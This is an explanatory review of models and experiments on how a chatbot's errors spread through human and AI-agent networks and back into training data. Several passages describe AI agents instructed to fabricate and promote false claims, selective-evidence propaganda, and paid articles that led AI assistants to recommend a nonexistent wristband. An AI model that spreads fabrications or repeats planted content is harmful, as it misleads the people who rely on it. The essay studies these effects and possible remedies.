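Now suppose that half the residents give the chatbot a weight of 0.1 and the other half never use it. Everyone still gives 0.2 to evidence, and the rest of their weight to the average of the whole town, m. Once beliefs settle,

user's credence = 0.7 × m + 0.2

non-user's credence = 0.8 × m + 0.2

The average of the two must equal m, so m = 0.75 × m + 0.2, which gives m = 0.8. Users end at 0.76 and non-users at 0.84.

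If the residents never talked to each other, users would end at 0.67 and non-users at 1. Conversation therefore raises users by 9 points, lowers non-users by 16, and reduces the town's average from 0.83 to 0.80.

The chatbot has moved the town 20 points toward the error, but a pollster who compared users with non-users would find a gap of only 8 points and might conclude that the effect is modest. The comparison misses most of the effect because non-users have absorbed the error from their neighbors.

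### How well the model fits people

These results assume that people give the source the same weight each time it repeats itself and that they combine views by averaging. A Bayesian who knew the chatbot was repeating a stored answer would lower their credence only once.

Many people seem to be closer to DeGroot's model than to Bayes' rule. *Networks* (2016), a review by economists, concludes that people are far from Bayesian even in very small networks, and that several field experiments fit simple averaging better. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a Mexican university, and estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students learned as Bayesians. A source that never updates might therefore affect different groups quite differently.

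The size of b is harder to estimate. In an experiment described in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, 36 people who knew their partner was a computer algorithm gave its judgments an average weight of 0.28. If residents consult a chatbot in one round out of five and give it that weight each time, b averages about 0.056. That is close to the 0.05 in the example, but the experiment was small and didn't involve a chatbot.

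The weights also vary in practice. In the *Crowd control* experiments, people gave others' estimates more weight when these were further from their own, but in some earlier studies the weight fell at large distances. If people judge the source by how plausible its claims are, it will pull less on those who firmly disagree with it and more on those who half believe it.

The result also depends on how people average. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that people combine their own estimate of a quantity with other people's by a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, 100 and 10,000 combine to give 1,000, rather than the 5,050 that ordinary averaging gives. The nearest equivalent for credences is to average log odds. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.99, the chatbot's answer expresses 0.01, e is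 0.2 and b is 0.05. The town ends at 0.79 with ordinary averaging, but at 0.94 if people average log odds. Averaging log odds, however, gives a source more influence the more certain it sounds. If the chatbot's answer expresses a credence of 0.0001 instead, the town ends at 0.86.

People may also hold on to their first opinion. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which each person keeps giving some weight to that opinion, which acts in the same way as evidence in the formula. If everyone starts at 0.7 and gives that starting view a weight of 0.2 and the chatbot a weight of 0.05, the town ends at 0.56 instead of 0. Stubborn people therefore make a group harder to mislead when it starts out roughly right, but also harder to correct when it starts out wrong.

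### Stubborn and forceful agents

Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, studied groups that contain several stubborn agents with different opinions, such as political parties or media outlets. Everyone else meets one person or source at a time, at random moments, and moves part of the way toward its view, so the group's opinions never settle. In the clinic example, the evidence and the chatbot act as two stubborn agents with opposite opinions. A resident's credence would rise after a walk past the clinic and fall after a session with the chatbot. If these meetings happened in the same proportions as the weights, the credence would average 0.8 over time, but on any given day it could be well above or below that.

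The same researchers proved that in large groups where people mix quickly and have few direct links to stubborn agents, most members have about the same average belief in the long run. Suppose users in the half-and-half town give the chatbot a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and everyone gives evidence a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The town's average belief is still 0.8, but users now end at 0.796 and non-users at 0.804. Avoiding the chatbot gives hardly any protection when people learn almost everything from each other.

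*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009), an earlier paper by some of the same economists, had more hopeful results. It models "forceful" agents, who influence others disproportionately but occasionally learn something in return. Because even these agents eventually take in some of what others know, the group reaches a consensus, and the researchers derived limits on how far it would be from the average of everyone's initial information. In certain very well-connected networks, this gap disappears as the group grows, as long as the number of forceful agents stays fixed and none of them influences the whole society. The gap is largest when several forceful agents learn only from people they have probably already influenced.

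A popular chatbot has users throughout society, so it doesn't meet the conditions for the hopeful result. Those users also don't change its weights between releases, which makes it more like a stubborn agent than a forceful one. A new version may be trained on what people have written since the last one, but some of that writing will repeat the old version's mistakes.

### Misleading people with true results

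A source can also mislead a group without making any false statements. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's campaign against research linking smoking to cancer. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of polarization, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than an old one, which succeeds 50% of the time. Policy makers start out doubtful that the new treatment is better, with an average credence of 0.25, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every study and sends the policy makers only those that by chance favor the old treatment. All of these results are real, and the policy makers apply Bayes' rule to everything they receive.

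The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will find that it worked for fewer than half of the patients. With 100 patients, about 13% of studies will find this, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand will. In many of the simulations with small studies, the scientists reached the right conclusion while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

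Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the studies were larger and when the new treatment was much better than the old. Adding scientists to the field didn't reliably help if each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because the additional studies gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Some of the propagandist's influence came from double counting, since a policy maker could hear about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers prevented this, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar.

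In DeGroot's model, a false source and good evidence produce a compromise belief, such as 0.8. In the propagandist model, policy makers eventually approach certainty in either the true view or the false one. Each round, the scientists' results multiply a policy maker's credence by an average factor above 1, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the product of these factors is above 1, policy makers will approach the truth, and the propagandist will only slow them down. If it is below 1, they will approach the false view, and further research will only move them there faster. A slightly larger propaganda effort can therefore reverse the outcome if it moves the product from above 1 to below 1, but otherwise it makes no lasting difference.

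The policy makers are Bayesians who take each result at face value, unaware that somebody has selected their evidence. Chatbot users may be in a similar position when a system searches the web and summarizes only some of what it finds. Selected evidence can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues also modeled journalists who try to be fair by reporting one study from each side, and found that these journalists could mislead the public in much the same way.

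### When the group is judging the AI

In these models, the group tries to learn a fact about the world. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulated students trying to learn how good an AI tool is. Their main example with a stubborn student has ten students who all trust each other. One uses the tool for every assignment and updates their belief by Bayes' rule after each score. Eight don't use it and learn only from classmates. The tenth is a "partisan" who insists that the tool's proficiency is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it is actually 0.8. After each assignment, everyone except the partisan moves part of the way toward their classmates' beliefs.

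Everyone learned the right figure without the partisan, but nobody's belief ever settled once the partisan was added, even though accurate scores kept arriving. The students went on thinking that the tool was either quite good or quite poor, and the probabilities they gave to each shifted back and forth. They didn't compromise on a figure such as 0.55, because the model averages whole probability distributions. The eight who didn't use the tool always ended up thinking the partisan's figure was more likely.

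When one stubborn student happened to be right, students who didn't use the tool typically settled on the right answer after about 43 rounds, compared with about 2,300 when no student was stubborn. In simulations where all ten students distrusted each other, they did worse than when they trusted each other. Only 16% learned the right figure, and almost all of these had used the tool themselves.

The simulations suggest that good test results might not be enough to give people an accurate idea of a chatbot's reliability if one respected person keeps dismissing or exaggerating it. However, the source that never updates in these simulations is a person rather than an AI system, and real students can change whom they trust.

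### False claims among AI agents

Testing how falsehoods spread is cheaper with AI agents than with people. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads messages, searches for information and acts over many steps. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues put six agents in each group. They instructed one, the fabricator, to promote a false claim and the other five to judge it. They wrote 540 such claims about things that don't exist.

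In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web and read their neighbors' messages and their notes from earlier rounds. Then they accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which other agents could find in later searches. The table shows how often agents accepted a claim when asked on their own and after ten rounds in a group.

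| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Companies have since released stronger models. Even so, the results show that a model's answers in isolation are a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. Qwen3-32B accepted none of the claims when asked alone, but nearly all after ten rounds.

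Adding fabricators made little difference. With five other agents, acceptance rose from 84.4% with one fabricator to 88.5% with five. In groups of ten, replacing four honest agents with fabricators raised it from 83.4% to 89.4%. Acceptance was already too high to rise much further. The averaging model also predicts a small effect, because a single fixed source is enough to persuade a group that has no other evidence. The agents had almost no other evidence, since the ordinary pages on the simulated web never mentioned the invented things and so didn't contradict the claims.

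The models' training gave them some resistance. Across four Qwen models, average acceptance was 97.8% for the most plausible claims and 82.4% for impossible ones. Their acceptance was also much higher for claims about commerce (98.1%) than about mathematics (72.4%). New products appear all the time, so an invented one is hard to rule out.

In another test, the researchers removed the fabricator at round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than a percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both models they tested. Leaving the fabricator in place added at most 2.6 points. The averaging model gives a similar result without evidence, because a group that has reached agreement stays there after the source leaves. With evidence, the remaining error is multiplied by (1 − e) each round, so the town with e at 0.2 would lose half of its error in about three rounds. Removing the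 fabricator in the experiment didn't remove all of its influence, since its articles were still on the simulated web and the other agents still had their notes.

Yu and colleagues also tried four remedies. Reminding agents from the start to think independently and weigh the evidence reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labeling the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%. Corrections that addressed the specific claim after it had spread worked better. Articles refuting it, which competed with false articles in each search, lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

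The risk extends beyond simulations. The researchers describe a March 2026 investigation into paid services that had published many promotional articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice.

### The same falsehood with and without trust

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) directly varied how much five simulated inhabitants of a mining settlement trusted a source. The inhabitants all received the same false statement about a load of ore that had never existed. They trusted the source in three runs (a setting of +0.6) and distrusted it in three others (−0.5). When they trusted it, they tried to act on the falsehood 961, 837 and 877 times in the three runs. When they distrusted it, they never did. With the trust check bypassed completely, they made about as many attempts as when they trusted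 the source.

In this system, trust has either its full effect or none, whereas in DeGroot's model a little more trust produces a little more influence. The inhabitants made a huge number of attempts mostly because they are simple rule-following programs that can't learn from failure. A person who went to collect the ore and found none would have stopped long before the 800th trip.

The experiment also doesn't show that distrust is better overall. In the runs meant to compare honest advice, the source gave the inhabitants no true information, so the researchers couldn't measure what the distrusting ones would have missed. The falsehood never entered the settlement's official record, because the simulation checked every attempted action against the actual state of the world and refused all 5,455 attempts based on the false statement. Checking actions before they take effect can therefore limit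 the damage from a false belief without correcting the belief.

### What AI agents can show about people

Experiments with agents can show that a mechanism works, such as a false claim outlasting its source through notes and old articles. They are poor evidence of how often people would accept such claims, because people can visit the clinic, lose interest in the subject or laugh at the person promoting the claim. Acceptance among the agents also ranged from 35% to 94.5% depending on the model, so there is no single figure to apply to people.

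Agents also depart from the averaging model in ways that people may not. Averaging can't take a group outside the range of its members' starting opinions, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that averaging models fit deliberating agents poorly, partly because the agents' opinions can leave this range. One possible cause, identified in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), is that language models distort credences when they put them into words, each in its own way. Llama's messages expressed lower credences than the model had received, while GPT models exaggerated in both directions.

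Such distortions can build up until a group is confidently wrong, even without a fixed source. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and each message makes the speaker's credence sound 0.02 lower than it is. A group that averages these messages will fall by 0.02 in every round. If its members also give their starting view a weight of 0.2, the group will level off at 0.42. In the experiments, too, agents that kept some weight on their initial views were much less affected.

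### Network experiments with people

A direct test would put a chatbot that keeps making a false claim in a group of people who talk to each other, and track their beliefs over many rounds. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a July 2026 review, calls for experiments that compare human, AI and mixed networks while varying the number of AI members and their positions. The few experiments that include people answer parts of the question.

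In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a grid. Over eight rounds, neighbors passed each other statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Polarization, measured by how much opinions varied across the grid, ended at 0.45 with only people, at an average of 0.36 with only Grok agents and at 0.20 with half of each. Statements denying the link disappeared from the mixed grid.

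The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. The uncertainty they report for the Grok networks implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The task also asked people to pick and rewrite the statement their group would most likely agree with, not the one they thought was true. The results therefore measure agreement, which a group can reach on a false answer as well as a true one.

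Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested an accurate source. In late 2024, 1,265 people rated how much they believed political statements on a five-point scale, saw three responses and could then change their ratings. Some people saw only other participants' responses, while for the rest, one of the three came from an AI bot that argued for the truth in a style suited to the reader. Ratings moved toward the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it.

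Participants then chose three accounts to follow. About 70% of those who had seen the bot followed it at least once. They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, on average 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 in the group without the bot. This would matter for the averaging model, because a source that changes whom people listen to has more influence than its direct weight implies. But the comparison seems to exaggerate the difference, because the researchers left out the most accurate account each person followed to allow for the bot's perfect accuracy. This removed only the bot for people who followed it, but it removed the most accurate person that everyone else followed.

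The researchers warn that a malicious bot built in the same way could spread misinformation. Their experiment doesn't show how strong that effect would be, because people may find true statements easier to accept, especially when they can compare them with other participants' answers.

In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020), participants estimated quantities before and after seeing other estimates, some of which came from "virtual influencers" that the researchers had programmed to give false estimates. Many people moved only part of the way toward what they saw. The groups tended to guess too low, so false estimates that were too high sometimes made them more accurate.

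The formula for the town still applies if people's evidence is biased. Suppose the true value is 100, people's own observations suggest 70, and a fixed source gives 160. With a weight of 0.2 on the observations and 0.05 on the source, the group ends at (0.2 × 70 + 0.05 × 160) / 0.25 = 88, which is closer to the truth than 70. If the source gave 40 instead, the group would end at 64, which is further from the truth. The second case is more worrying for chatbots because they may share their users' misconceptions.

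## When the system learns from the beliefs it has shaped

The company could retrain its chatbot to stop it from wrongly describing the clinic as closed on Saturdays. Training the new version on the clinic's current opening hours would correct the error, but training it on residents' posts might not, because some residents are repeating the old version's answers.

Suppose the company uses only what residents believe. In each round,

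AI's new answer = k × AI's old answer + (1 − k) × average of people's credences

A higher k means slower updating, and at k = 1 the AI is a fixed source. Residents still give a weight of 0.05 to the chatbot and 0.2 to evidence from the world. The town settled at a credence of 0.8 in the truth with a fixed source, but if k is below 1, the town and the chatbot both end at 1. Once the chatbot's answer matches the town's average, only the evidence still shifts that average. The remaining error halves about every four rounds if k is 0.5, and about every nine if k is 0.9.

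If residents have no evidence, retraining only produces a compromise between the town's starting belief and the chatbot's. Suppose the town starts at 0.9, the chatbot starts at 0, and k is 0.5. They meet at 0.82, which is much better than the 0 the town would have reached with a fixed source. But if the chatbot starts at 1, which is correct, and the town starts at 0.2, they meet at 0.27, whereas a fixed source would have brought the town to 1.

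### An AI that trains on its users

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, adds AI to DeGroot's averaging model. Each person starts with one independent observation of an unknown quantity and makes no further observations. The group's best possible estimate is the average of them all. The "learning gap" is the distance between this average and the belief the group finally shares. There can be a gap even without AI, because some people have more listeners than others.

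The AI follows the equation above, except that some people's beliefs can count for more in its training data, perhaps because they write more online. The researchers divide society into a majority and a minority, whose members listen mostly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to be linked to a given member of their own group as to a given outsider. The majority's observations should then have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but without AI they have 76%, because the minority gives the majority about three times as much weight as it gets back.

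Suppose everyone gives an AI a weight of 0.1, and the AI counts everyone's beliefs equally. The majority's influence falls to 74% if k is 0.1, to 71% if k is 0.9, and almost to the ideal 67% if k is 0.99. Slow updating (a high k) works well because the AI's first answer is a fair summary of what people observed before they talked to each other. A slow AI keeps most of that summary, while a fast one soon replaces it with beliefs that conversation has already tilted toward the majority.

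A developer won't know exactly how divided a society is or which groups rely on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that narrow the learning gap across a wide range of societies. They proved that a range of weights works if k is above a certain threshold, but that none works below it, except perhaps isolated values that a developer could hardly hit.

The table shows why, using the same two groups. It covers two extreme cases, in which one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other hardly at all. For each case, it gives the share of training weight the majority must have for the AI to narrow the gap.

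| Who relies on the AI | Fast updating (k = 0.1) | Slow updating (k = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the majority | 62% to 85% | 58% to 76% |
| Only the minority | 19% to 48% | 56% to 75% |

If updating is slow, any share from 58% to 75% works in both cases, including the majority's true share of the population, but no share does if updating is fast.

Favoring one group in training often backfires. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and gets more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes learning worse, and the damage grows as the groups become more separate. Giving the minority extra weight can help when people rely little on the AI, but only if the groups are moderately separate. If the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects, and if they hardly talk to each other, the feedback exaggerates its effect.

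The test is demanding, since an AI that fails it might still help in most real societies. The model also leaves out the main drawback of slow updating. It includes no news, so an old answer can't go out of date. A chatbot that retained 99% of its old answer in each round would have kept naming Keir Starmer as prime minister long after he left office.

### Why local systems do better in the model

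Acemoglu and colleagues then add a second topic. Each group has first-hand information about one topic and none about the other. For example, residents of two counties might each have first-hand information only about their own county's commissioner race. Each topic has a local AI that trains only on the beliefs of the group with first-hand information about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. The researchers prove that these local AIs improve learning on both topics, and that replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one.

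Suppose the right answer on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. With the same two groups and no AI, society ends at 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. Local systems raise these to 0.86 and 0.51 when k is 0.5 and the informed group gives its system a weight of 0.2 while the other group gives it 0.1. A global AI can't match this because it uses the same training weights for both topics, which makes the two results always add up to 1. Any gain on one topic is therefore an equal loss on the other.

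Part of the local systems' advantage comes from the setup. People who know nothing about a topic are still counted as holding an opinion of 0, so any system that ignores them will do better. The developer also has to know who is well informed, which is easier for county politics than for a disputed medical treatment. The result against global systems assumes that they can't use different training weights for each topic. A large AI company that did so could get much of the benefit.

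### Hearing one's own evidence back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, even though everyone in its model keeps getting new evidence. People tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these and reports back. Each person treats the AI's report as independent, although it includes what that person said earlier. So people count their own evidence twice, become more confident, and tell the AI so, and the AI includes that added confidence in its next report.

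Suppose n people each count the AI's stated evidence at a fraction w of its face value, and the AI counts each person's at a fraction u. The group locks in to a false estimate if

n × u × w > 1

With 100 people and both fractions at 0.2, the product is 4. Each trip from the people to the AI and back then multiplies the recycled evidence by four, while new observations only add to it, so the early observations outweigh everything that comes later. If both fractions are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the recycled evidence shrinks with each trip and the group learns the truth.

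In the clinic example, the group's beliefs always ended up matching the evidence, because people who simply average don't give more weight to a source that has become more confident. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, and the group might become certain of a figure that is off by 1%. A larger group isn't necessarily in more danger, since people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million strangers may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

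### When errors grow

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow the average error in what people believe and the error in what the AI tells them. In a simplified notation,

society's new error = (1 − v) × [(1 − s) × g × society's error + s × AI's error]

AI's new error = k × AI's error + (1 − k) × society's error

Here v is the share of error that people remove in each round by checking or forgetting, and s is the share of their information that comes from AI. The amplification, g, is the factor by which errors grow as people pass them on. It is above 1 if, for example, social media platforms promote false stories because they are striking.

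Errors die out or grow depending on one number. Take the larger of the two current errors and call it M. Society's new error can't be more than (1 − v) × [(1 − s) × g + s] × M. If the factor in front of M is below 1, society's error falls below M, and the AI's error follows because the AI learns from society. Both then shrink toward zero. If the factor is above 1, the same argument applied to the smaller of the two errors shows that both must grow. So the condition for stability is

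(1 − v) × [(1 − s) × g + s] < 1

Bos and Bosi derive a more general condition that includes a regulator who filters out part of the AI's error before it reaches people. If the regulator filters out nothing, their condition reduces to the one above. The value of k affects how fast errors shrink or grow, but not which of the two happens.

Suppose AI amplifies errors by a factor of 1.2 and supplies four fifths of people's information. If people remove 30% of the error in each round, the total error is multiplied each round by 0.7 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.81, and errors die out. If they remove only 10%, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.16 ≈ 1.04, and errors grow.

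A network without AI is stable if (1 − v) × g is below 1, and adding AI cannot make it unstable as long as people keep checking as much as before. The stability condition fails only when amplification is well above 1, and a larger AI share then lowers the number that must stay below 1, because it replaces conversation that magnifies errors with a source that only passes them on. Bos and Bosi write that heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering when the network is stable without it, but by their own formula no filtering is needed in that case.

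AI can still cause instability if it leads people to check less. In the example, the network would be stable without AI if people removed 30% of errors, since 0.7 × 1.2 is 0.84. It becomes unstable if the arrival of AI cuts that share to 10%. Later in the paper, Bos and Bosi let people choose how much to check, and checking falls as AI becomes more common or less accurate. This pattern comes from an assumption about the costs of checking, which they don't measure. The assumption is plausible, since people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere.

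The table uses the same equations to compare a fixed AI with a retrained one in the two cases above. Both AIs start with an error of 1, and k is 0.5 for the retrained one.

| Error people remove each round | Fixed AI | Retrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Society's error settles at 0.43 | Both errors shrink, halving about every 5 rounds |
| 10% | Society's error settles at 1.32 | Both errors grow, doubling about every 21 rounds |

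An AI that isn't retrained stays as wrong as it was, and in these cases the harm it does is limited. If the AI is retrained on what people believe and they catch most of its errors, it learns their corrections, and everyone ends up better off than with the fixed AI. Otherwise, it learns their exaggerations, and the harm is no longer limited.

The contrast between the stable and unstable cases is sharper here than it would be in practice. Errors vanish completely in the stable case only because the model assumes that retraining never introduces new ones. The equations are also approximations that hold when beliefs are close to the truth, so they show that small errors won't die out in the unstable case, but not how large they will become. If people in conversation simply average their beliefs, amplification is exactly 1 and any amount of checking makes the system stable. Whether real conversation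 magnifies errors therefore matters more in this model than how many people use AI.

### Less reason to learn

An AI that is usually right could also leave a group worse informed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people whose effort to learn helps them with their own problem and adds a little to what everybody knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets working software, and may also post the solution on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. If an AI fixes the bug, the programmer has less reason to learn and never posts a solution. Meanwhile, existing knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

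How bad this gets depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If it is above 4, shared knowledge can shrink until none is left. When little shared knowledge remains, the reward for learning is proportional to its square root, while the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square. If that knowledge then halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the former effort. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to half its former level, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

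When the elasticity is above 4, a sufficiently accurate AI makes this collapse certain, however much people knew at first. Below 4 there is no such trap, but a more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge. People may still be better off because the AI's advice improves their decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a mild technical condition, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

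The complete collapse depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that advice about a person's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investors, who need to understand stocks and bonds as well as their own tolerance for risk. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although the paper mentions AI's part in designing new proteins. When the economists let AI generate some general knowledge by itself, part of the stock of knowledge survives even if people stop learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences, and argues that including older people would change its results about stability.

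Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably varies a good deal, since doctors must complete years of training whether or not a chatbot could answer their questions, while a hobby programmer can stop learning at any time.

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi note that some of this reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. A solution in a private chat doesn't help other programmers, but an AI company might still train on it. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems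 and publish what they find, which could even increase shared knowledge.

### What developers train on

Real training data differ from the data in all these models, because developers don't average the current beliefs of their users. They typically start with a very large collection of text, much of it written before chatbots existed, remove duplicates and pages that look unreliable, and add books, code and other selected material. Keeping the old text makes retraining more like slow updating. Removing duplicates stops exact copies of a claim from counting many times, but if a hundred residents each put the chatbot's error in their own words, their versions would probably stay in the data.

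Some later training uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. These checks provide evidence from the world that can correct an AI even where most people are mistaken. Qiu and colleagues list such sources, along with human fact-checking, among the forces that work against lock-in. Ratings from users and paid raters contribute to lock-in, because what people like to hear depends partly on what earlier versions of the AI have told them.

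Web search makes the loop much faster. A new model may take months to train, but a chatbot with search can find a false article the day it appears. Yu and colleagues' agents spread false claims this way, through each other's articles. Retraining slowly therefore helps a company less if its chatbot also searches pages full of AI-written text.

Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones. Rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappeared, an effect called model collapse. The result is a reason for caution about training data, but the study involved no people, so it provides no evidence about how people and AI systems influence each other.

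Qiu and colleagues looked for such influence in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as one would expect from a feedback loop. But in some cases variety increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users or make different tasks popular, which would change what people write about without changing what they believe. Even when a group's beliefs do become less varied, the cause may be that its members have come to agree on something true.

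The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that discussed political and social questions and repeatedly consulted an "authority", a language model that summarized their opinions. The agents' views converged, and the agents became more confident. In one run, about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court, opinions started in two camps and ended in a narrow cluster after 200 rounds. The simulation shows that the loop can occur when the agents trust the authority and have no other source. But the questions were matters of opinion, so it can't show that the loop makes false beliefs more common than true ones. A direct test would have to follow a single false claim from a chatbot's answers into its users' writing and then into the next version's answers.

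## Measures that could make AI reliability easier to track

A chatbot's error is less likely to spread to its users, and from them into later training data, if people can tell which answers to doubt. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed several measures to help people do this. Each would restore something people can usually rely on with human speakers but not with machines. The table lists the measures from most to least tested.

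| Measure | What it would restore | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written context notes | A false statement gets a correction that later readers see | Use at scale on X and a field trial |
| Stated uncertainty | Sounding sure is a sign of being right | Many experiments with people, with mixed results |
| Declining to answer | The speaker stays silent when ignorant | Many tests of models, but few of how people respond |
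| Public track records | A source that is often wrong loses trust | Published rankings, but little evidence on how they affect users |
| Provenance tracing | Hearers can tell whether reports are independent | Source links in wide use, but full tracing only a proposal |
| Legal responsibility | Somebody answers for a false statement | A few court rulings |

### AI-written context notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social media platform X attach a short correction or explanation to a misleading post. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, with only people rating them. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

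*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for adding AI-written notes to posts on X. Users request a note on a post, or ask the chatbot Grok whether the post is true. An AI writer then searches for evidence and either drafts a note or declines. Other models filter out weak drafts, and volunteers rate the rest. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

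The researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that met this standard in June 2026. The daily number of such notes rose 86% in the year after AI writers began contributing. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer on X for three months. Both had helped write the 2025 proposal, so they were not fully independent of it. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and the gap was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher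 in 54% of the remaining comparisons. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, partly because AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

These ratings measure helpfulness, and a false note can seem helpful. Requiring agreement between opposing raters makes it harder for one side's false belief to get through, but it doesn't stop a misconception that both sides share. Critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24% versus 23%). They called AI notes unnecessary more often (37% versus 26%), in many cases because the AI had taken a joke literally.

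X also gives AI writers something to lose. It limits how many notes each one can submit according to its recent hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write 500. Bad notes therefore reduce an AI writer's influence, while a chatbot that gives a bad answer can still answer as many questions as before.

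Context notes do little for private chatbot answers, because other people can't see the answers and so can't request or rate notes on them. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes extending AI-written notes to the whole web. Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a short post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it but could be too much for an answer with one reader. SpaceXAI's note writer uses versions of Grok, so a user who asks Grok about a post and then sees a note on it may get the same error twice.

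### Stated uncertainty

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then 40% likely to be wrong, and an unhedged one about 5%. If the chatbot instead hedges 30% of both its right and wrong answers, hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong, at 10%, so the hedge doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

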